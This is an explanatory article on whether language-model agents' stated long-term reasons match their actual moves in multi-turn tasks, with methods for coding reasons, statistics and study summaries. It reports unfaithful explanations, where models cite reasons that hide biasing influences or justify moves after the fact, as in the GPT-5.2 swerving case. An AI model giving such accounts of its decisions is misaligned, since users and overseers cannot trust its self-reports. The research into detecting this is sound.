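# Do language models act on the long-term goals they cite? Stated reasons and actual decisions in sequential tasks

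## Written reasons, decisions and outcomes in a task with many turns

A large language model is a computer program that continues text, one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, after developers have trained it on an enormous body of writing. If it has access to software that executes commands, it can also play poker, repair code or buy shares. This combination is called an agent, which Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". A harness, which is ordinary software around the model, controls what text the model receives, which commands it can use and when the work continues.

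Agents often work on sequential tasks, in which the model makes repeated decisions and each one changes the situation it faces later. For example, an agent that spends all its cash on Monday cannot buy stock on Tuesday. Researchers can ask the agent to write a reason for each decision, and the agent may cite a long-term goal, such as keeping a business solvent for a year. Reasons and decisions each have a horizon, which is how far into the future they take consequences into account. A decision may have a different horizon from the reason given for it.

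### What happens in one turn

The usual structure of a turn comes from *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022). At turn t the agent receives an observation o_t and chooses an action a_t based on its context, c_t = (o_1, a_1, …, a_{t−1}, o_t), which is everything it has observed and done so far. ReAct also lets the agent write a "thought" in free language. A thought doesn't change the environment or produce an observation, but it is added to the context, so the model reads it again at later turns. A written reason can therefore influence later decisions even if it had no part in the decision it accompanies. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several look-ups, thoughts raised the share of correct answers slightly, from 25.7 percent when the model only acted to 27.4 percent.

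In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, Wang (2026) had language models play simulated Texas Hold'em. Each turn, the model receives a few lines of text telling it, for example, that it holds the ace and king of spades, that the pot has 15 chips, that it must put in 10 to stay in, and that it can call, fold or raise. One version of the instructions asks the model to reason step by step, then put its decision on a separate line, and finally submit the move in a fixed format that the software can parse. Only the submitted move affects the game. The model writes its reasoning because the experimenter asked for it, and another version of the instructions forbids everything except the move.

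Many recent models also produce a reasoning trace, the text they generate while working towards a decision, before they write an answer. Researchers cannot always read this trace. OpenAI, for example, does not return its models' raw reasoning to customers, so anyone studying those models has to use the reason given in the visible answer, which is a separate text.

### What carries over between turns

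The model normally stays the same from one turn to the next, so continuity comes from the text that the harness sends back. Harnesses differ a good deal in how much they send. At one extreme, the agent in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) received the current map of a small grid world at each step, but no earlier maps or moves. ReAct keeps the full record. Long jobs outgrow the context window, which is the limited amount of text a model can process at once. As remedies, Anthropic describes replacing the old record with a summary and having the agent write notes to a file that it reads again later. A summary can leave out a detail that only later turns out to matter.

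A model may not receive its reasoning from earlier turns. By default, OpenAI's models from before GPT-5.6 receive the messages of earlier turns without the reasoning behind them, while the GPT-5.6 models receive both. Claude models can build on earlier reasoning if the customer's code sends it back, according to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*. If the conversation moves to a model that cannot read that reasoning, the system drops it without raising an error.

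These settings matter for any comparison across turns. Suppose an agent writes at turn 3 that it will save its cash until turn 10, then spends it all at turn 5. If the harness discarded that plan at turn 4, the agent no longer had it when it spent the cash. The behaviour is still inconsistent, and a user might object to it, but the fault lies in how the harness handles memory.

### From goal to outcome

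Each turn can be described as a sequence of goal, reasoning, stated conclusion, action and outcome. The stated conclusion is the decision the model writes down, the action is the move, order or command it submits, and the outcome is what follows from that action. Each stage can fail in a different way.

A model's reasoning can serve a different goal from the one in the prompt. For example, an agent told to keep a shop solvent for a year might reason only about this week's sales. Researchers call this goal drift when it happens gradually. The mismatch is harder to spot when the agent mentions the year but doesn't use that time frame in the rest of its reasoning.

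The reasoning itself fails when it starts from false inputs or contains a miscalculation. In poker, a player needs to estimate equity, roughly the share of the pot the hand can expect to win. Wang compared the models' estimates with simulated values. Of Claude Haiku 4.5's mistaken decisions that could be analysed, about 38 percent came with an equity estimate that was off by more than 0.15. An error like this can lead to a bad move even when the rest of the reasoning is valid.

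The break can come at the stated conclusion, when the model announces a decision that does not follow from the text above it. In one turn logged by Wang, the model put its equity at 0.42 and the price of staying in at 0.167. It then restated its rule, which requires a raise whenever equity exceeds the price by more than 0.05. The margin was 0.253, but the model announced a call, citing the hand's "marginal strength". Breaks like this made up about 33 percent of Haiku's analysable errors and 8 percent of DeepSeek-Reasoner's.

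In Wang's experiment, the models rarely announced one move and submitted another. The submitted move contradicted the one announced on a separate decision line in 0.7 percent of Haiku's decisions, 1.4 percent of DeepSeek-Reasoner's and 1.8 percent of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's. When Wang instead used a simple program to guess the conclusion from the running prose, the apparent rate for Haiku and Gemini rose to between 22 and 26 percent, largely because the prose mentions several possible moves before settling on one. Much of the apparent mismatch between stated and actual decisions can therefore come from misreading the stated decision.

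Some failures are hard to assign to a single link. Okcu and colleagues describe three cases in which the model, when asked separately about the map, correctly reported that a direction was blocked, but the agent moved in that direction anyway. Researchers call related failures, in which a model gives the right rule or answer and then acts against it, the knowing-doing gap.

The last link is between action and outcome. An action can follow from the agent's reasoning and still end badly, because the outcome also depends on chance, opponents and the rules. A bad outcome therefore doesn't show whether the agent acted on its reasons.

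### Plausible reasons and faithful ones

A reason that seems sensible to a reader is plausible, but it may not be faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the process that produced the model's decision. They argue that human judgement measures only plausibility, because people who could already see the real process would not need an explanation. To illustrate the danger, they describe a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a persuasive explanation that had nothing to do with how the prediction was made. They also want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, because any explanation short enough to read leaves something out.

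A stated reason can be faithful even when the decision is poor. A model that takes a short-term profit and writes "I am taking the profit now" has faithfully described a short-sighted decision. A match between reason and action also does not prove that the reason is faithful, because a model can choose a move first and then write a reason to fit it, which researchers call post-hoc reasoning.

Tests of faithfulness in written reasoning began with single questions. Turpin and colleagues (2023) placed biasing examples in the prompt. The models' answers followed the bias, but their written reasoning gave other explanations without mentioning it. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) altered the reasoning, for instance by cutting it short or inserting a mistake, and checked whether the answer changed. In the tests that cut it short, the reasoning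 changed the final answer less than 10 percent of the time on three sets of science questions and more than 60 percent of the time on algebra problems. The same model can therefore depend on its written reasoning much more in some tasks than in others.

A task with many turns allows tests of long-term reasons that are impossible in a single exchange, where there is only one answer to compare with one piece of reasoning. Over twenty turns an agent may give the same reason twenty times, and an observer can check whether the decisions it justifies this way have anything in common. The harm from a short-sighted decision may also appear only several turns later, when the agent has less cash or fewer fish to work with. But testing is also harder over many turns, because each decision changes the conditions for the next and makes turns difficult to compare.

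### Two kinds of instability

People often begin to doubt an agent's long-term reasons because its results are volatile, which can mean two things. Within-run volatility is how much decisions or results change from turn to turn in a single run. Between-run variance is how much results differ when the same model repeats the same task. An agent whose results swing widely but identically in every run has high within-run volatility and no between-run variance.

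Results can vary widely between runs of the same agent on the same task. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on office software, one model scored 0.80 on an expense-reimbursement task in one run and 0.10 in another. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) covers ten runs each of six agent configurations on software-repair tasks. Results differed between runs even at temperature 0, the setting at which a model should always pick its most likely next token. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka ran six pairings of agent and model 52 times each on one task, improving a program that predicts flight delays. Accuracy scores from identical runs had a standard deviation of 0.0107, which was larger than the 0.0095 gap between the best and worst pairings' averages. A conclusion about an agent's character drawn from one run may therefore reflect only that run.

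None of this variation amounts to a mismatch between reasons and decisions. Some of it is luck. The poker hand above, with equity of 0.42, will lose more often than it wins, but staying in is still correct because it requires equity of only 0.167. A player who always stays in with such a hand will win and lose chips while following the same rule.

Other participants can have the same effect. In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) built a simulation called GovSim, in which five agents fish a lake that holds up to 100 tons. The remaining fish double each month up to that limit. If each agent takes 10 tons, the lake refills. If four take 15 and the fifth takes 10, the lake falls to 60 tons by the next month, whatever the fifth agent wrote. Sometimes the rules alone have this effect. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026)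 includes a version of the fishery in which the lake's capacity shrinks until it can yield 28 units a round, but the five agents need 35 to stay in the game, so harvesting alone cannot save them all.

Adapting sensibly to new information also makes an agent's decisions swing. A long-term plan may require heavy buying one month and none the next because prices have changed. An agent that never varied its decisions would be ignoring what it observes.

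### An invented example

In this invented example, one agent fishes alone in a fishery that works like GovSim's. The stock starts at 100, and whatever remains after each harvest doubles, up to a maximum of 100. At every turn the agent writes the same reason, "protect the stock".

To compare the reason with the harvests, an observer has to express the reason as a number. If the stock is S and the harvest is x, the next stock is the smaller of 100 and 2(S − x). The stock does not shrink if 2(S − x) is at least S, so x can be at most half of S. Piatti and colleagues call this limit the sustainability threshold. The agent harvests 40, 65, 30 and 60.

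| Turn | Stock | Half the stock | Harvest | Left in the lake | Next stock | Fits the reason? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50 | 40 | 60 | 100 | Yes |
| 2 | 100 | 50 | 65 | 35 | 70 | No |
| 3 | 70 | 35 | 30 | 40 | 80 | Yes |
| 4 | 80 | 40 | 60 | 20 | 40 | No |

Only two of the four harvests fit the agent's stated goal. The large harvests did not even increase the total catch. The agent caught 195 fish in four turns and left 40 in the lake, whereas taking 50 each turn would have brought in 200 and left 100.

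Turns 1 and 2 are the most informative pair. The stock was 100 and the written reason was "protect the stock" both times, yet the harvest rose from 40 to 65. The reason doesn't explain this change, which may have come only from randomness in how models generate text. The harvest of 40 is consistent with the reason, but the reason may not have produced it, since a habit of picking round numbers would fit just as well.

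It is harder to tell where the chain broke. Suppose the agent assumed that the fish would triple instead of double. Then 65 would be a reasonable harvest at turn 2, because the remaining 35 would refill the lake, and the fault would lie in the agent's reasoning. The same mistake would not justify the harvest at turn 4, where the 20 remaining fish would triple to only 60, down from 80. A three-word reason doesn't show whether the agent made this mistake, so researchers prefer to have it write out its estimates as well.

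The threshold is also debatable, because "protect the stock" might only mean keeping the lake from collapse, which in GovSim happens when fewer than 5 tons remain. All four harvests pass that test, but so would a harvest of 95 tons from a full lake. On that reading, the stated reason permits almost any harvest and so explains very little. It makes sense to define the phrase before looking at the harvests.

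How much an agent's harvests vary is a poor guide to whether it is acting on its long-term goal. An agent that finds the lake at 40 might take nothing, then 30 when the stock recovers to 80, then 50 when it reaches 100. These harvests vary a great deal, but all of them fit the goal. Another agent might take 55 three times in a row. Each harvest exceeds half the stock, and the lake falls from 100 to 90, then 70, then 30.

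## How to measure whether reasons and decisions match

The fishery example had four turns and one reason, so an observer could check each harvest by hand. With hundreds of turns and reasons worded in many ways, researchers need a procedure that someone else could repeat with the same result. A careful procedure has five steps, although several published studies skip at least one.

1. Record the written reason and the action at every turn.
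2. Fix the categories of reason, such as "long-term" and "short-term", before comparing reasons with actions.
3. Have coders, who may be people or models, label each reason without seeing the action.
4. Label each action by a separate rule that ignores the reason.
5. Test whether the first label predicts the second.

### Recording the reason and the action

*Game Reasoning Arena* (Cipolina-Kun, Nezhurina and Jitsev, 2025) describes software that has language models play board and card games. The model must reply with two labelled fields, one for its reasoning and one for its action. A program can then read the action directly, which avoids the errors that inflated Wang's mismatch rates when a program guessed decisions from prose.

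The reasoning field comes before the move because a model generates text in order, and a reason written after the move could not have influenced it. Putting the reason first makes influence possible but doesn't rule out post-hoc reasoning.

The wording of the prompt can also skew the results. Cipolina-Kun and colleagues instruct the model to "think through the game strategy and explain your reasoning". A model that follows this instruction will write about strategy whether or not strategy affects its moves, so a high share of strategic reasons is weak evidence by itself that the model acts on them. Prompts can change actions too. In *Integrated Design and Governance of Agentic AI Systems through Adaptive Information Modulation* (2024), wording meant to make agents balance short-term and long-term payoffs moved a model from never cooperating to cooperating about half the time. Researchers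 therefore need some runs with a neutral prompt to see what a model does without such instructions.

### Sorting the reasons into categories

The simplest way to sort reasons is by keyword. Cipolina-Kun and colleagues count words such as "win" and "fork" as signs of reasoning about how to win, and "block" and "prevent" as signs of defence. Keywords are easy to apply consistently, but they don't account for context. A search for "long run" would put "this pays off in the long run" and "there is no long run to worry about" in the same category.

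People who read for meaning can also build their categories from what they find, which researchers call inductive coding. Kim, Seo and Kim (2024) did this in *Fine-Grained and Thematic Evaluation of LLMs in Social Deduction Game*, using a game in which six citizens know a secret location and one spy has to work it out without being caught. Four models took turns as the spy over 168 games. Three annotators drew up initial labels for faulty reasoning from 15 randomly chosen game logs, with the models' names hidden. They refined the labels in five rounds over five months, until their agreement stopped improving, and then labelled 506 reasoning steps from the 168 games.

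In 59 of those steps, the spy treated its own earlier remarks as evidence from another player. In 32 it relied on events that had not happened, and in 21 it confused its own role or goal with a citizen's. One Llama 2 spy wrote that its question might help to "potentially identify the spy". That reason serves the opposing side's goal, but the model wrote it after choosing to ask a question, so it can't be why the model made that choice. The annotators also read the surrounding game, so they weren't blind to what the spy did.

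Coders have to agree with one another before their labels are worth testing. The raw percentage of agreement is misleading, because two coders who label almost everything "long-term" will agree most of the time without reading carefully. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each coder uses each label. Suppose two coders each label about 72 percent of reasons long-term. By chance, they would both choose "long-term" about 52 percent of the time and both choose "short-term" about 8 percent of the time, so p_e is about 0.60. If they actually agree on 84 percent of reasons, kappa is (0.84 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.60, which is 60 percent of the possible improvement over chance. If each had labelled 90 percent of reasons long-term, chance agreement would be 0.82, and the same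 84 percent would give a kappa of only 0.11.

Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more coders. Kim and colleagues report values between 0.486 and 0.646 for their categories of faulty reasoning, which they call moderate agreement. Random labelling errors usually weaken the link between reasons and actions measured in the final test, so a weak link may come from the coders rather than the model.

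Models now do much of this coding, and they can do it well. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, took classification tasks from 14 political science studies and gave the same instructions to 13 models and three doctoral students. All but one older model agreed with the students about as often as the students agreed with each other. The models also tended to disagree on the same texts as the students, and agreement rose in both groups when the researchers clarified a vague set of instructions. Disagreement between coders is therefore a useful sign that a category is vague. For example, in Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, two model coders agreed less on whether a reason "modelled" the opponent than on whether it mentioned the time horizon.

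According to *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), even a language model that labels data with 95 percent accuracy can bias a result if its errors are related to what the researchers are studying. Suppose the model sees the agent's action and tends to label unclear reasons "long-term" when the agent invested. The labels would then correlate with investment even if the agent's reasons had nothing to do with its choices.

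Hiding the action from the judge prevents it from interpreting the reasoning to fit that action, but some studies deliberately show it. In *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (2026), a model judge receives the state of the hand, the player's reasoning and the final move, then scores their consistency from 0 to 2. The judge can catch outright contradictions, such as a raise after reasoning that clearly points to a fold. When the reasoning is mixed, though, knowing the move may make it easier for the judge to justify it.

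### Labelling the actions by a separate rule

The rule for actions has to define which moves count as long-term in each situation. In the fishery, the rule was to take no more than half the stock. In a business, it might be to spend at least a tenth of available cash on equipment. As in the fishery, researchers should choose the threshold before they see the results.

*Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) applies the same separation to games in which players try to outguess each other. It estimates the depth of strategic thinking once from the model's text and once from its move. If the text is deeper than the move, the model has described more sophisticated reasoning than it acted on. The move can also be deeper than the text, which means the written reasoning leaves something out. A similar comparison works for planning horizons. For example,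 a model may discuss the next ten turns in its stated reasons but choose an action that makes sense only for the next one.

One action often fits several reasons. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a standard test of long-term thinking, two players repeatedly choose to cooperate or defect. Defecting earns more in any single round whatever the other player does, but both players earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026), a model played opponents with fixed strategies, and the researchers asked it what kind of opponent it was facing. When the opponent moved at random, the model identified it correctly only 26 percent of the time, yet gave the best move an average probability of 0.87. Defection is the best reply to a random opponent, and the model already preferred to defect when it was unsure, so its good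 play was not evidence that it had identified the opponent correctly.

The same problem arises with horizons. If a machine pays for itself within a week, an agent planning one week ahead and one planning a year ahead should both buy it. Turns are informative only when the two agents should act differently. A reason such as "I want sustainable growth" has the same weakness as "protect the stock", since it can justify both buying now and saving for later.

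### An invented example with 200 reasons

Suppose an agent running a small business decides 200 times whether to invest or keep its cash, and gives a reason each time. Coders who cannot see the decisions label 130 of the reasons long-term and 70 short-term.

| Label on the reason | Invested | Did not invest | Total | Share invested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term | 78 | 52 | 130 | 60% |
| Short-term | 35 | 35 | 70 | 50% |
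| All | 113 | 87 | 200 | 56.5% |

We can measure whether the agent's reasons and decisions match by comparing how often it invests when it gives a long-term reason with how often it invests when it gives a short-term one. The rates are 60% and 50%, a difference of 10 percentage points. The agent mostly gives long-term reasons and invests more often than not, but those two facts alone don't show that its reasons and decisions match.

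A researcher can check whether chance could produce a difference of this size by dividing it by its standard error, the typical size of chance variation in the difference. With an overall rate of 0.565, the standard error is √(0.565 × 0.435 × (1/130 + 1/70)), or about 0.073, so z = 0.10 / 0.073, or about 1.4. This is below the conventional threshold of 1.96, which chance alone would reach in either direction about 5 percent of the time.

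The reasons also don't help predict individual decisions. Someone who guesses "invest" after a long-term reason and "keep the cash" after a short-term one will be right 78 + 35 = 113 times, the same as someone who always guesses "invest".

This result doesn't rule out a moderate link between reasons and decisions, because the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from about −4 to +24 percentage points. Some of the 52 cases in which the agent mentioned the long term but didn't invest may not be mismatches, since the agent could have been short of cash or saving for something better. A link could also appear even if the reasons had no influence. If the agent tends both to write about the long term and to invest when it has plenty of cash, its cash balance could produce the whole difference. Researchers can check this by comparing turns on which the agent had similar amounts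 of cash.

### Why whole runs have to be resampled

The calculation above treats the 200 decisions as independent, which they almost certainly are not. Suppose they came from ten runs of twenty turns. At each turn the model may read its earlier reasons and actions, so a model that wrote about growth and invested at turn 5 is more likely to do both at turn 6. In the extreme case, it repeats the same reason and action throughout each run, and the 200 decisions provide only ten independent observations.

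Schessl (2026), in *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot*, gives a formula for part of the loss. If r_x is the correlation between one turn's value and the next for one measure, and r_y is the same for the other, then n turns are worth about

n × (1 − r_x r_y) / (1 + r_x r_y)

independent ones. With 200 turns and correlations of 0.8 and 0.33, that comes to about 116. In the investment example, the z value would fall from 1.4 to about 1.0.

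The formula doesn't account for another kind of dependence, because all turns in a run share whatever made that run unusual, such as an early windfall. The usual remedy is a cluster bootstrap. A program draws ten runs at random from the original ten, allowing repeats and keeping each run's turns together. It calculates the difference in investment rates, then repeats the process thousands of times. The middle 95 percent of the results form the confidence interval. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) states the rule as resampling "the cluster and never the row", and *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* computes its intervals by resampling whole games.

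In *Post-Training Recipe, More Than Model Family, Shapes Multi-Agent LLM Conversational Behavior* (2026), one set of intervals was about 1.5 times wider with resampling by group than when each chain of messages was treated as independent. If the interval in the investment example widened by the same factor, it would run from −12 to +32 points.

Ignoring dependence between turns can produce false findings. In Schessl's simulations with no real association, the ordinary test gave false positives in up to 71 percent of cases when both measures persisted from turn to turn. In a set of 202 real conversations, 30 of 65 apparently significant associations (46 percent) failed a test that allowed for dependence. However, one user supplied most of the turns in that set, and the share was at most 5.3 percent in three public collections of dialogue. Resampling is less dependable when there are few runs,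 so a researcher with a fixed budget usually learns more from extra runs than from longer ones.

### Measuring volatility

The simplest measure of within-run volatility is the switch rate, the fraction of turns after the first on which the agent changes its action. An agent that plays invest, invest, wait, invest switches on two of those three turns, a rate of 0.67.

Researchers can calculate the same rate for the reasons. The fishing agent never changed its reason, but it switched between harvesting less than half and more than half of the stock at every opportunity, so the rate was 0 for its reasons and 1 for its decisions. A gap like this is worth investigating, but the decisions may have switched because the situation changed. To check this, researchers can compare the decision rate with how often the best long-term action switches.

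For money, investors often measure the largest percentage fall from a peak, called the maximum drawdown. If an account goes from 100 to 120, 90, 130 and then 104, it falls 25 percent from 120 to 90 and 20 percent from 130 to 104. Its maximum drawdown is 25 percent, even though it ends with a 4 percent gain.

Measuring between-run variance requires several runs from the same starting point. For results such as profit, the standard deviation of the final values is a natural choice. When each run either succeeds or fails, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that succeeds in nine runs out of ten scores 0.64, and one that succeeds in five out of ten scores 0. An agent that always fails scores 1, so the formula measures consistency, not quality.

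Runs with similar results can involve different actions, so Rabanser and colleagues also compare how often each action occurs in different runs, and how many insertions, deletions or substitutions would turn one sequence of actions into another. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) cites an experiment on HotpotQA in which agents produced 2.0 to 4.2 distinct action sequences per ten runs of the same task. If the agents' stated reasons hardly vary across these runs, they can't explain the differences in behaviour.

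### Changing the factor that the reason cites

A counterfactual test directly checks whether the factor named in a reason influenced the decision, which even a strong statistical link does not show. Suppose an agent writes that it is investing because twenty turns remain. A researcher can return to the saved state of the task, change the number of remaining turns to one, and have the model decide again. The researcher must also change any other mention of the number, so that the prompt does not contradict itself, and keep everything else the same.

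Testing whether a factor affects decisions takes repeated attempts, because a model can respond differently to identical text. If the agent invests in 30 of 50 attempts with twenty turns left and 28 of 50 with one turn left, the number of turns probably matters little. If the second figure is 5, it matters a great deal. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) adds a check on the explanation that comes with the new decision. A faithful explanation mentions the changed factor if that factor altered the decision and omits it otherwise.

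The change must be large enough to matter on the agent's own reasoning. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran prisoner's dilemma tournaments in which the chance that a game would end after each round was 10, 25 or 75 percent. Each player earned 3 points a round for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, while a player who defected against a cooperator earned 5 and left the other with nothing. Consider an opponent that cooperates until the other player defects, then defects for ever. If d is the chance that the game continues, and there is no limit on its length, the expected totals are:

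- always cooperating: 3 / (1 − d)
- always defecting: 5 + d / (1 − d)

Cooperating earns more than defecting when d, the chance of another round, is above 0.5. It earns 12 points against 8 when the chance of ending is 25 percent, but 4 against about 5.3 when that chance is 75 percent. An agent that cooperates for the sake of future rounds should therefore keep cooperating when the chance of ending rises from 10 to 25 percent, and stop when it reaches 75 percent. Not reacting to the smaller change would not count against its stated reason.

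*Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) varies the horizon by comparing games that have a stated probability of continuing after each round to games that last a known number of rounds. In the last round of a game of known length, there is no future cooperation to protect, so a model that still cites future cooperation is giving a reason that no longer applies.

A broader version of the test measures whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) had 18 models decide questions such as whether a patient had heart disease, and randomized whether the answer or the explanation came first. Other models then predicted the original model's answer to a slightly different case, with and without the explanation. The score is the gain in accuracy divided by the largest gain possible. If accuracy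 rises from 70 to 76 percent, the score is 0.06 / 0.30, or 0.2.

The explanations helped prediction for every model, with scores from 0.11 to 0.37. But between 5 and 15 percent of explanations were so misleading that all five predicting models gave the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve, citing a principle of "not taking active measures". When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and women, it swerved. Either answer would have looked reasonable alone. *Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes faithful self-description as a form of consistency between what a model reports about itself and how it behaves across a set of inputs.

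The counterfactual test is also limited because it doesn't show whether the written reason affects the decision. An agent that stops investing when only one turn remains has responded to the number of turns, but it may have taken that number straight from the prompt without using its written reason. To test the reason's effect, researchers have to change the reason and keep the situation the same.

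## Studies that label the reasons and compare them with the moves

Researchers can also label a model's stated reasons by category, without altering them, and compare the labels with its moves or the final result. Two studies from 2025 did this with reasons about the future. One compared the labels with wins and losses in a Vietnamese board game. The other used the prisoner's dilemma, where a short calculation shows which move serves a long-term goal.

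### Long-term reasons in Ô Ăn Quan

Ô Ăn Quan is a mancala game played on a ring of ten ordinary squares, five on each side, with a "Mandarin" square at each end. On each turn, a player picks up all the pieces in one of their own squares and drops them one at a time into the following squares, in either direction. If the square after the last piece is empty and the one beyond it holds pieces, the player captures those pieces, and keeps capturing while the pattern repeats. For example, if a player moves three pieces from square 1, the last lands on square 4. If square 5 is empty and square 6 holds four pieces, the player captures all four. A large capture can leave a player short of pieces later, so the move that captures the most now may be a poor one over the whole game.

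*Can LLMs Play Ô Ăn Quan?* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested three of Meta's open-weight Llama models, with about 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, on the board game in its title. At each turn, the model received the board, the rules, a persona such as "defensive" or "greedy", and its own thoughts from the previous round, then wrote a reason and a move. Each model played 50 games of up to 25 rounds against the 70B model. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash labelled each reason as short-term gain, long-term strategy or ambiguous.

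| Model | Short-term reasons | Long-term reasons | Ambiguous | Won against 70B | Drew | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 70.18% | 23.42% | 6.40% | 24% | 24% | 52% |
| Llama 8B | 41.87% | 57.67% | 0.46% | 38% | 22% | 40% |
| Llama 70B (against itself) | 34.50% | 64.86% | 0.64% | 34% | 24% | 42% |

The share of long-term reasons rose with model size, and Nguyen and colleagues suggest that larger models may plan more deeply and play less impulsively. The results only partly fit this. The 8B model gave fewer long-term reasons than the 70B model, but it won 19 of the 50 games between them and lost 20.

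Fifty games are too few to rank the 8B and 70B models. The 95 percent interval for the win rate is about 26 to 52 percent for the 8B model and 28 to 54 percent for the 70B model. The 70B model's win rate is 2 percentage points higher, but the interval for that difference runs from 22 points lower to 26 points higher. The 3B model's record is clearer, with 12 wins and 26 losses, a deficit of 28 points with an interval from 5 to 51. The 3B model, which gave the fewest long-term reasons, therefore did play worse than the 70B model, but with only three models, size alone could explain both its reasons and its results.

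The paper's table of results is also ambiguous. Its first column is headed "Model (as opponent)", which could mean that the percentages are the 70B model's wins against each opponent. Nguyen and colleagues discuss them as wins for the model listed, and the table above follows their reading. On the other reading, the 3B model beat the 70B model by 52 percent to 24. The 8B and 70B models are nearly tied on both readings. Nguyen and colleagues mark the 70B model as the first player in its games against itself, but don't make clear which model moved first in the other games.

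A more basic problem is that a win rate summarises hundreds of moves, and the study never tested whether a long-term label predicted a different move. The game allows such a test because it has no chance or hidden information. A program could list what each legal move captures immediately and mark the greedy action, the one that captures the most. If the labels describe how the model plays, then in similar positions it should pass up the largest capture more often after a long-term reason than after a short-term one. Without that comparison, the 64.86 percent figure describes only the reasons the 70B model wrote.

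The labels are uncertain because Nguyen and colleagues report no check of them against human readers. They told Gemini that the game involves "maximizing long-term advantage", which could have led it to label unclear cases as long-term. Gemini labelled less than 1 percent of the two larger models' reasons as ambiguous, which may be because those models wrote very clearly or because Gemini tended to avoid the label. The researchers also asked the players which move "fits your strategy", which encourages strategic language whatever the model goes on to do.

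The differences in labels are also less certain because each model read its previous thoughts before writing new ones, so its reasons were not independent. With up to 1,250 reasons per model, the gap between 57.67 and 64.86 percent would give a z value of about 3.7 if every reason were independent. If the reasons carried only as much information as a quarter of that number of independent ones, z would fall to about 1.85, below the conventional threshold of 1.96.

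Nguyen and colleagues also counted the "planning steps" in each move and treated the count as planning depth. It exceeded 250 for some of the 70B model's moves, reached about 150 for the 8B model and mostly stayed below 100 for the 3B model. The count can't be the number of turns the model looked ahead, because a game of 25 rounds has only 50 turns. If a model works through a move by listing every piece it drops, the count mostly reflects how much it wrote. That could also explain why the count fell as games went on, since captures leave fewer pieces to drop. Nguyen and colleagues say that the models often struggled with multi-step planning and long chains of captures.

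The 8B model's reasons shifted towards short-term gain in the final rounds. Few rounds were left to plan for by then, so the shift isn't necessarily a sign of short-sightedness.

In a separate experiment, agents with five personas each played 50 games against an opponent that moved at random. The "strategic control" persona averaged 22.5 points and the "quick play" persona 22.4, and all five averages fell between 22.4 and 23.5. Telling a model to think strategically made almost no difference to its score, although careless play against a random opponent may not lower the score enough to show a difference.

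### When cooperation pays in the prisoner's dilemma

Payne and Alloui-Cros ran seven tournaments that allow a closer comparison, because every reason comes with a move that can be assessed using game theory. Each tournament had five phases. In six of them, two language models played ten fixed strategies and each other, and after each phase the high scorers gained copies while the low scorers lost them. The models knew the payoffs, the previous moves in the match and the chance that it would end after each round. They were told to maximise their total score, give their reasoning and then choose C for cooperate or D for defect. This produced 31,949 moves, each with a written reason.

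Game theorists call the unforgiving opponent from the previous section's calculation grim trigger. Against it, cooperating throughout beats defecting throughout when d, the chance of another round, is above 0.5, and the two are equal at 0.5. Defecting gains 2 points in the first round (5 instead of 3) but loses 2 in every later round (1 instead of 3). Cooperating therefore scores higher if the player can expect more than one further round on average.

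| Chance of ending after each round | d | Expected rounds | Total from cooperating | Total from defecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 10 | 30 | 14 |
| 25% | 0.75 | 4 | 12 | 8 |
| 75% | 0.25 | 1.33 | 4 | 5.33 |

Waiting a few rounds before defecting doesn't change the answer, because the chance of another round is always the same. The 30-round limit on matches doesn't change it either, because only about 5 percent of matches would reach the limit even at the lowest ending rate.

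The threshold depends on the opponent. Tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, so a player can alternate between defecting and cooperating, earning 5 and 0 in turn. Always cooperating does at least as well as this only if d is at least two-thirds, so cooperation is still better at the 10 and 25 percent rates. Against a player that moves at random, defecting is always better, however long the game lasts. A single defection at the 10 percent rate is therefore not evidence of short-sightedness unless we know who the opponent was.

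### How the models played as the future shrank

Two of the models played at all three rates. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated in 85.2 percent of its moves when the chance of ending was 10 percent, 76.8 percent when it was 25 percent and 2.2 percent when it was 75 percent. Its cooperation dropped sharply between 25 and 75 percent, as the calculation predicts. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini cooperated in 87.6, 87.1 and 95.7 percent of its moves at the same rates, so it cooperated most when cooperation was least advantageous. It had no copies left by the third phase of the 75 percent tournament.

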